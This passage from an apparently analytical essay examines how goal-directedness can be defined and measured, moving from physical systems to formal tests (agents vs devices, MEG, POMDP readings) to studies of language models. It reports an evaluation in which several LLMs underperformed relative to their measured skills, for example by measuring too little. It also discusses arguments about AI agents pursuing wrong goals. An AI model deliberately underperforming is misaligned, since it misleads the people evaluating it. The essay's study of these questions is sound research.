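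A ball in a bowl meets this criterion just as easily. The target is the bottom, the basin is the inside of the bowl, and if someone pushes the ball aside, it rolls back. *Defining optimization* lists this as a difficult case because most attempts to define optimisation include anything that starts in a basin of attraction. Flint, whose own example is a ball in a valley, accepts the result. Field theorists seem content with it too, claiming in an Aeon essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily that their theory "even explains falling rocks".

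The ball in a bowl is a problem because almost nobody thinks it has a goal. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force pushing the ball back toward the lowest point is proportional to its distance from that point. A heater with proportional control follows a rule of the same form, in which the extra heat is proportional to how far the room is below the set temperature. So we can't tell from the mathematics of returning to a point whether the cause is feedback or gravity.

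### Replies to the ball

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved purpose for active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the ball, which is passive when someone lifts and releases it. But they also classed a soaring bird as passive, because the energy it controls remains outside it. A bird that circles in rising air to gain height seems to have a goal, so the source of the energy is a poor guide to whether there is one.

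Flint replies that optimisation comes in degrees and that the ball is a very weak case. It still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but few other changes leave the outcome intact. A barrier across the slope would stop it, whereas a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. This reply works fairly well because it shows that the ball has no other way of getting there. The ball fails Bennett's unity condition for much the same reason, since the slope accounts for its every movement.

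The reply does little to distinguish the ball from the thermostat, since the thermostat can also do only one thing. It also requires counting disturbances, and a push to the north and a push to the east could count as two disturbances or one. Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb changes and by the size of those changes, but there are many ways to divide a system's state into dimensions. Calling the target set small involves a similar choice about how to measure sets of states. A single score for a system's robustness is therefore partly observer-relative, even though the system's response to a given push is not.

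Flint's notion of retargetability distinguishes the thermostat from the ball more clearly. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target that it reaches just as well as the old one. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it carry the ball to the top of the slope instead, and a slight turn of the thermostat's dial makes it keep the room at a different temperature. Tilting the bowl also moves the ball's resting place, but the tilt has to be about as large as its effect.

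Retargetability, the capacity to be given a different goal by a small change, would be a bad requirement for having a goal. Flint points out that retargeting a tree would require new genes in all its cells at once, and it is hard to imagine a small change that would make a digger wasp provide for something other than her young. Retargetability is better treated as evidence that some part of the system stores the target.

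Another reply is to ask whether anything has gone wrong when the system misses its end. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also describe goals as attractors, though temporary ones, and connect them with how an organism maintains itself. That gives them a standard for error. An animal that fails to find food starves, but a ball that sticks halfway down is not harmed. This standard excludes the ball, but it also seems to exclude the thermostat, which does nothing to maintain itself, and the torpedo, which blows itself up when it succeeds. Someone who started with the torpedo as a clear case of having a goal will find that unacceptable. The reply also abandons the original criterion, since reliable return to an end is no longer enough.

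One could also count a ball rolling downhill as pursuing a goal. McShea and Babcock warn that a sharp division between systems that can seek things and systems that cannot may hide arbitrary choices and a dependence on point of view. *Defining optimization* suggests that most people care about optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and those qualities depend on the observer. A ball rolling downhill surprises nobody, but if we excluded it only for that reason, we would be describing our own expectations. Flint's barrier gives a better reason to exclude it, because a ball stops at a barrier whether or not anyone expected it to.

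### Two kinds of reliability

So far "reliable" has meant that the system succeeds. It can also mean that attributing a goal to the system lets us predict what it will do, which is the sense relevant to Dennett and to formal tests such as the maximum-entropy measure. A system can be reliable in one sense but not the other. A man asleep on a night train reliably gets to Edinburgh, although he meant to get off at York, and anyone who thinks he wanted to go to Edinburgh will be surprised by what he does when he wakes up. The patient with the damaged cerebellum reliably spills his water, but supposing that he wants to drink it lets us predict a good deal, such as that he would accept a straw.

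A criterion based on success therefore can't tell a system that lacks the goal from one that lacks the ability. With people we can often ask, or offer a straw. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, look for a substitute that works for language models. They first measure the skills that a task needs, then calculate how well a model with those skills could do, and compare this with how well it does. Their measure is

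GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

where each term is an average score on the task. "Random" is the score from choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is the score that the model's own skills would allow. A model that makes full use of its skills gets 1, even if those skills are poor. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated them.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model types an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and a program reports the result. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model can repeat them. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement, and averaging sixteen measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm.

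In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find out what is achievable, Everitt and colleagues gave the same model a separate task of only estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. In each of 10,000 runs, a simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that looked tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to achieve 17 cm but builds a tower of only 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of an achievable 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

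The other tasks add further skills:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it, although 20% of actions go wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
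| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several made full use of their skills on the cognitive effort task. None appeared to do so on the information gathering task or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their results are uncertain.

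The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then went on to build a poor pair of towers.

The scores separate goal from ability to some extent. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the scores reflect a stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for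 it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did less well than its skills allowed.

Everitt and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of motivation and describe the models as slacking off. But combining several skills may itself be a skill, and measuring each part separately would not reveal its absence. They checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach a task, and they also ruled out the length of the text as the cause. This answers only part of the worry, because a model could know how to approach a task and still be unable to combine the skills it requires, just as a cook may know how to make each dish in a dinner but be unable to manage four pans at once.

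A low score may also come from a competing goal. If developers trained a model to be brief or to finish promptly, it could be pursuing that end very reliably when it stops after one measurement. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A score can also be too high, because a model that puts little effort into the separate skill tests as well will seem less able than it is. The method assumes that short tasks demand less commitment than long ones, which is plausible, but more so for creatures that get tired than for models.

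All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but dropped them because they often invented the environment's replies. No one seems to have published results from the same tests on newer models. The nearest later work is the grid study by Arghal and colleagues, whose model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons before it moves. They didn't measure its separate skills, but they tried to limit the problem of ability by showing it the whole grid. They had found that even leading models backtrack pointlessly when they can see only part of the grid.

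Some of the results still come close to separating goal from ability. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it can handle an intermediate step. When there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in about 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key. Since the key added no difficulty, some pull towards keys explains this behaviour more naturally than a lack of ability does. However, the fall in success is small and there were few runs.

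### From past behaviour to new situations

An attribution that has predicted a system's behavior so far may not continue to do so. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also worked on the block-stacking study, made this point in an online discussion of Dennett. He agreed that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency well, but he objected to the argument that an AI system might cause human extinction because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system, we can ask why it should keep doing so when it predicts human extinction, since nobody has observed the system in those circumstances. Shah concluded that such arguments need other support, such as facts about how the system works or what its training tends to produce.

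A reply in the same discussion was that we can count an attribution as reliably predictive only if it predicts behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as fitting past behaviour. We would then need assumptions about how the system works to explain why the attribution succeeds, but these would supplement the intentional stance without replacing it as an account of what an agent is.

I think we can accept the reply as a point about the definition, but in doing so we concede most of what Shah wanted. If being an agent requires that the attribution hold in situations nobody has seen, then past behaviour alone can't show that something is an agent.

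Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer can predict a system from its past behaviour. They make the observer's job easier by assuming that the system is an agent with a model of the world, that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model, and that the observer can see the utility. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it has been observed. The observer knows those effects too, but can't see the model.

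One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Two in five patients have a certain kind of blood pressure, here called type 1. B works for all of these patients, and A works for half of them. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which gives all of them type 1 blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

B looks like the obvious answer, but the data don't settle it. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other three patients in five once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The system may believe anything about them:

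- B works for the two patients in five already observed, and for anywhere between none and all of the other three, so its success rate is between 0.4 and 1.
- A works for one of the two already observed, and again for between none and all of the other three, so its success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The system's preference for B over A can therefore be anything from −0.4 (0.4 − 0.8) to 0.8 (1 − 0.2). If it is negative, the system will choose A. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed but lead to opposite choices.

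An observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. This is easier when the new situation was common in the old environment. Suppose that 90% of patients had type 1 blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. B would work for at least 90% of all patients and A for at most 55% (45% + 10%), so the system would certainly not choose A. Observing the system in more environments also narrows the range of possible results. But if the system knows only that something about the environment has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it interprets the change, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

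These results support Shah, since the limits hold even for an ideally rational agent whose goal we know. They also give the reply some support, because each extra assumption about the system's model can narrow the range of possible choices. The assumption about its goal matters most here. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has learned to pursue a substitute goal, such as its own notion of health instead of the one its designers measured. If the two notions nearly always agree, the observer can still put some limits on what the system prefers. If the observer knows nothing about how they are related, the observer can't put any limits on what it prefers.

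## Formal tests that set a goal-based description against a mechanical one

The limits that Bellot and colleagues found apply to an observer who already assumes the system is an agent. To decide whether it is one, the observer would need to compare descriptions with and without goals. Several researchers have formalized this comparison mathematically, but they disagree about which alternative the goal-based description must outperform.

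### Devices and agents

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimises. We can describe anything either way, so they calculate how probable each kind of description is, given what the system has done.

They begin with three informal cases. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "heat when the room is below the setting" and the goal-based description "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can pick a good move without looking ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat.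 But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal-based description "it wants to win" is only a few words long.

In the formal version, agents and devices start out equally probable. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability that an agent would have acted as the system did, given its inputs, and M_device is the same for a device. Each is an average over many candidates. M_device covers many input-output rules and M_agent covers many goals, and each candidate has a weight that reflects how plausible it was beforehand. One option is to give a description that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves it.

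In an invented example, a creature takes ten steps east, straight towards a lamp. The test compares only two descriptions, a device that "always goes east" and an agent that "seeks the lamp". Suppose the device description takes 2 bits to state, enough to pick one of four directions, and the agent description takes 5. Under either description, the creature makes the predicted move 97% of the time and each of the other three moves 1% of the time.

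1. Before the creature moves, the weights favour the device by 2^−2 to 2^−5, or 8 to 1.
2. Both descriptions predict ten steps east, so the ten steps leave the odds at 8 to 1. The probability that the creature is an agent is 1/9, or 11%.
3. Someone moves the lamp so that it is due north of the creature, and the creature turns north. That step had a probability of 0.97 if it seeks the lamp and 0.01 if it always goes east. The odds shift by a factor of 97 and now favour the agent by about 12 to 1.
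4. After a second step north, they favour the agent by about 1,200 to 1.

Someone who still preferred to describe the creature as a device could propose the rule "goes east for ten steps, then north". This fits everything so far, but it needs perhaps 6 more bits to say when the creature turns and which way, and another 6 each time someone moves the lamp. The input-output rule "steps towards the light" is a more serious rival, because it is about as short as "seeks the lamp" and makes the same predictions on open ground. We could tell the two apart by putting a wall between the creature and the lamp. A creature that seeks the lamp would go round the wall even if it had to walk away from the light for a while, but one that only steps towards the light would get stuck.

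Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move based on the kind of square in front of it (six possibilities) and the direction of its last move (four). That makes 24 situations and 4^24 possible rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the four balloons but sometimes errs, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

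| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Set off for one balloon, then turned to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
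| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the odds that the triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent are about 940 to 1. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led to it. The result for the triangle that changed course depended heavily on whether the agents in the comparison could change their goals. If they couldn't, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description was better.

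The calculation gave the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device. But giving every move a probability of one in four would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description. The calculation compares only these two descriptions, so it classifies a system that fits neither under whichever fits less badly.

Orseau and colleagues grant that one may be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but they think the temptation goes away once we notice its simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but their calculation did not compare this rule with a wish to avoid walls, because the only goals it included were the four balloons.

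The choice of candidates can reverse which description the test favours. Applying the formulas from the grid to the creature's first ten steps east, with four lamps in place of the balloons, gives those steps a probability of about 1/44 for an agent (1/4 for having the right lamp as its goal, times 1/11 after averaging over the error rates). The probability for a device is 1/286, because it could have followed almost any rule. This favours the agent by 6.5 to 1, whereas the invented weights favoured the device by 8 to 1 on the same steps.

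Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge, although they were aiming for a mostly non-anthropocentric definition. They also discuss weights that penalise devices for long computations. These weights don't penalise agents for planning, so nearly everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. That may be sensible, but we can't tell from a system's behaviour that doubling is the right correction.

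### Doing better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal-based description with a weaker alternative, uniform chance. It defines a system as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions better than chance by supposing that it is optimising that function.

They don't require the system to be good at it. For a single decision, they model a noisy optimiser that takes action a with probability

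π_β(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β u(b))

where u(a) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. When β is 0 the optimiser chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more often. They chose this formula because, of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, it gives the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. The score is then

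MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over the actions that the system really takes. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a series of decisions one adds up the terms, and the unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting optimiser also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

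Now suppose there are four moves, of which one is best (utility 1, against 0 for the others), and the system takes it 90% of the time. The best-fitting β solves e^β / (e^β + 3) = 0.9, which gives e^β = 27. This optimiser gives each of the wrong moves a probability of 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.033 − ln 0.25 = −0.095 − 0.340 + 1.386 ≈ 0.95

A system that chose at random would score 0, and one that always took the best move would score ln 4, or 1.39. Each move the tested system makes multiplies the odds that it is a noisy optimiser, rather than choosing by pure chance, by about 2.6 on average. Its score is the same whether it spreads its errors over the three wrong moves or always makes the same one, because all three have the same utility.

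MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility. It does depend on the number of options. For example, a score of 0.95 is impossible in a single choice between two moves, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, since the score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the system did so well, or so badly, by accident. They add that scores for doing badly could be given a minus sign.

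They also scored simulated systems in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in the top right corner, a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the system upwards. As the systems' behaviour became more random, their scores for the grid's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2 and then almost to 0. A measure of goal-directedness should fall in this way, though the test is fairly easy.

MEG also compares the goal-based description with chance, which is easy to beat. Suppose the creature has exactly ten steps to reach the lamp. Going east is then the only best move at each step, so the creature gets the maximum score of 13.9 nats, even if it would have walked east whatever happened to the lamp. The comparison with devices can detect this if "always goes east" is given enough weight, but MEG includes no such rule. It therefore leaves out Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal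 should let us predict more than we could by simpler means, and a thermostat would also score well.

The observer also has to choose which outcomes to consider. If she may use any utility function over the actions themselves, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, since we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by scoring outcomes such as the squares a system reaches. But if the observer leaves out the outcome a system really pursues, the score will be too low. They say that MEG measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking.

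Another weakness is that the score depends on the situations the system happens to meet. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might help to separate a system's real goals from goals that merely fit its behavior.

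### Reading beliefs into internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give up the contest between descriptions. They assume that we know exactly how a system works inside, and try to read its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent collects rewards but can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from clues. A reading assigns a belief to each internal state, in the form of probabilities for the possible states of the world. It has to meet two conditions:

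- When an input moves the system into a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief and the input.
- In every internal state, the system's output must be the best action for an agent with that belief and those rewards.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. They read m as the machine's confidence that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below about 0.119 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose that m is 0, so the machine is sure that the world is in state 2, and it outputs action 1. In the model of the world that goes with this reading, that action leaves the world in either state with equal probability. Input 1 then arrives with a probability of 1/5 if the world is in state 1 and 3/5 if it is in state 2. If the machine receives input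 1, Bayes' rule puts the new probability of state 1 at

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's mechanism is a formula with no term for beliefs. For this state and input, it gives 15/20 − 1/2, which is also 1/4. The formula matches the belief-based result for every other state and input too, and earlier work had shown that the machine's outputs are the best possible, so the reading is consistent.

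This test is very demanding in one respect, since beliefs must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But the beliefs only have to be consistent and can all be false, because Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave the system's real surroundings out of the definition. The rewards are also part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives any.

This allows odd readings, even of a thermostat. We would normally say that when its sensor is cold it believes the room is cold, and that it turns on the boiler because it wants the room warm. But we could also say that it takes the same signal to mean that the room is hot, thinks its switch turns on a cooler, and wants the room cool. Given those beliefs and that desire, it does what it should. To exclude the second reading, we would have to add the assumption that a system's beliefs are mostly true, which Dennett's observer makes from the start.

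McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states. They study "as-if agency", which is what it takes for a system to behave as if it were an agent, whether or not real agency requires more. Even if a thermostat isn't really an agent, as sceptics argue, we can still say in what sense it behaves like one.

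Their readings consist of an imagined environment and a success signal that the system can't see. A reading is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system has a permissible reading, because the imagined environment can be one where nothing the system does affects its success. All behaviours are then equally good, so that reading fits any system.

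That reading is trivial, but a stronger result holds for deterministic systems, which always do the same thing in the same circumstances. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove that for each such system there is an environment and a goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. For example, any departure from what the system actually does could permanently ruin its chance of reaching the goal. Dennett's lectern can again be read as staying where it is because it believes that moving would ruin its chance.

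There are usually many less extreme readings too. Beliefs and desires can compensate for each other, as they did for the mouse that stayed at home, and here the observer may also vary the environment the system supposedly believes it is in. An example from McGregor and colleagues can be retold with two rooms. Nine times in ten, a woman succeeds at once and enters a room where the left lever would bring another success. Otherwise she fails and enters an identical-looking room where the right lever would bring her first success. If she wants to succeed at least once, she should always pull the right lever, since in the first room she has nothing left to gain. Someone who saw only the lever-pulling could say that she thinks she is probably in the second room, or that she thinks she is probably in the first but doesn't care about a second success. Both readings fit everything she does from then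 on.

McGregor and colleagues think their theorem is a problem for Orseau and colleagues because it casts doubt on whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle. The theorem rules out any test that only requires some goal to fit the behaviour. But the goal that can always be found for a deterministic system usually has a very long description, because stating it means listing everything the system does, and a test that gives long descriptions little weight would hardly count it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a goal would rarely, if ever, be a useful explanation, and they say their framework can't yet be used to determine which readings are better. Whether behaviour can identify agents therefore depends largely on whether simplicity can pick out the right reading.

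### The same behaviour from different goals

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour just by favouring the simplest explanation. They treat a policy as the result of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. If we knew that the planner was perfect, we could infer a good deal about the reward. But people are not perfect planners, so we have to infer both from the same behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy.

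A father who lets his daughter beat him at chess may make the same moves as a bad player who is trying to win. Watching him play other people helps us tell the difference only if we assume that his skill doesn't change with his opponent. Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies even to an observer who knows his whole policy, including what he would do against every possible opponent. As a reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* observed, the planner-reward pairs that fit a policy include one that combines the exact opposite of the true reward with a planner that minimizes the reward it is given.

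Simplicity gives us little reason to reject that pair, because changing "maximises reward" to "minimises the opposite of reward" adds only two minus signs, which hardly lengthens the description. For people, simplicity may even favour a wrong answer. The true account of a person has to include all the ways she forgets, miscalculates and gives in to temptation, and it may be shorter to say that she plans perfectly and wants exactly what she gets. Mindermann and Armstrong show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true pair from others that would be disastrous to act on. They conclude that we need additional assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

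The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either, even if one is less likely to be true. To help someone who drinks, though, we need to know whether she wants the drink or wants to stop, even if both explanations predict the same behavior.

The result affects each of the formal tests differently. MacDermott and colleagues build part of it into their measure, MEG, which always gives a utility function and its opposite the same score. MEG can't distinguish a mouse that loves cheese and plans well from one that hates cheese and plans perversely, but it can still show that the mouse's movements have something to do with cheese. Orseau and colleagues limit the problem by fixing the planner in advance, apart from its error rate. This is the kind of assumption Mindermann and Armstrong say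 we need, and nothing in the triangle's behaviour justifies it.

If we allow any planner at all, we can't tell whether there is a goal, because one possible planner ignores the reward and simply follows the policy, which amounts to calling the system a device. The tests can still be useful because an observer often knows something about a system besides its behaviour, though that knowledge comes from outside the calculation. For example, we know that the father has played chess for years.

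### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises several objections to MEG and related measures and concludes that "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

In the first case, a mouse walks around a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good because none can get it cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They argue that this definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours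 do all score the same, but a score of 0 means that assuming the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than chance, which is the right result for this grid.

A better objection is that a hungry mouse searching a grid without cheese, corner by corner, would also score 0 for getting cheese, although it may want some very much. MacDermott and colleagues can only answer that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, and that we should test it in a grid that has cheese.

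Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They concede that the same proof may cover this case. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the proof may not apply here, since the mouse does make choices and these lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof depends on all policies achieving the same expected utility, which is also true here. The best-fitting optimiser therefore chooses at random, and the score is 0. This holds even if the model has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its end in the black hole, although the proof is stated for outcomes that the system's decisions don't influence. If the mouse would rather fall in later than sooner, its choices do matter, but then it has a different utility function.

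The case of the two mice is harder, because both can smell the cheese, each can see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. In a causal diagram, each decision would influence the other, and MEG can't handle such loops. This difficulty partly comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard set up the case, because nobody can respond to a decision that is being made at the same instant. If each mouse sees what the other did a moment ago, the loop disappears. The best move for one mouse may still depend on the other's strategy, though. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that. We can score either mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings, provided that the other's strategy stays fixed. MacDermott and colleagues offer no method for mice that adapt to each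 other, and the methods from game theory that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss quickly become too slow. This seriously limits the measure's use, since AI systems increasingly deal with people and with each other, but the difficulty of calculating goal-directedness doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most important objection concerns granularity, or how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now or be content to get it tomorrow, and legal ownership might or might not satisfy it. They see no general way to tell a system that pursues one goal from one that pursues the same goal with an extra condition.

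We could answer some questions about a mouse's goal by experiment, for instance by swapping the cheddar for brie. Other questions are between goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation we can arrange, so behaviour can't decide between them. MEG still scores each of these goals, but the scores don't always identify the right one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a mouse's movements affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, then it scores at least as high for getting the cheese as for ending its hunger, even if ending its hunger is its real goal.

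Something similar happened in CliffWorld when they enlarged the goal from one square to four. They built each system to be optimal for its goal, but the score for that goal fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21 as the goal became easier to reach. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each system, and that function's score stayed between 32 and 36. The systems always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the one they were built to optimise.

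Rajcic and Søgaard think that a score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system and doesn't reveal any underlying property, because several interpretations can each predict the system well. Orseau and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they called their own definition of agency relative. Rajcic and Søgaard say they don't consider the measures misguided and could accept them as practical tools if researchers stated the assumptions openly.

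But the general conclusion is stronger than the cases support. Choosing different variables can change which of two systems gets the higher MEG score. A defender of MEG could compare choosing variables and utility functions to choosing feet or metres to measure a table, because two observers who make the same choices will get the same score. The comparison is only partly successful, because we can convert feet into metres without changing which of two tables is longer.

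Suppose cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability. One mouse always goes to the cheese and another always goes left. If we score them on whether they get the cheese, the first gets 0.69 and the second gets 0. If we score them on which side they end up on, the scores are reversed. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can't use the formula to decide which mouse is more goal-directed until we have said what kind of outcome we are interested in. But observers who choose different outcomes can still agree that the first mouse follows the cheese and the second doesn't, since that is true whichever outcome they choose.

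## Tests that change the consequences of an action

Under another criterion of agency, an action is goal-directed if it depends on its consequences and on whether the system currently wants them. An experimenter can test this by changing either one and seeing whether the action changes too. For example, a mouse that follows the cheese and a mouse that always goes left behave the same way while the cheese is on the left, so the experimenter has to move the cheese to tell them apart.

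### The wasps that stopped repeating

The digger wasp, or Sphex, is the standard example of an animal that seems to fail such a test. Fabre got one wasp to repeat her inspection of the burrow about forty times in a row by moving her cricket each time. Cognitive scientists have often used this story to show that insects follow rigid routines.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces nearly all retellings of the anecdote to a 1963 book by an engineer, Dean Wooldridge. His apparent source was a popular biology book, but he left out an American wasp, described in the same paragraph, that dragged her prey straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham, who studied that wasp around 1900, reported that she inspected again four times on one day and seven times on another before she stopped. In a 1985 study, the most careful that Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps and moved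 the prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten pulled the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also serve a purpose. Some wasps use the trip into the burrow to turn round so they can grab the prey, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck on the way in.

Moving the cricket is a poor test of this criterion because it doesn't change what the inspection achieves. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends came closer to a good test with a related wasp that looks after several nests at once. He gave the wasps plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside, and found that what a wasp saw on her inspection affected how much food she brought, sometimes into the next day. When he moved their prey, wasps of the same species repeated their routine up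 to twenty times. The same kind of animal can therefore seem inflexible in one experiment and responsive to the needs of its young in another.

### Making the reward unattractive

Psychologists developed a better test for rats. Outcome devaluation means making a reward unattractive, then testing whether the action that used to earn it declines. It has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
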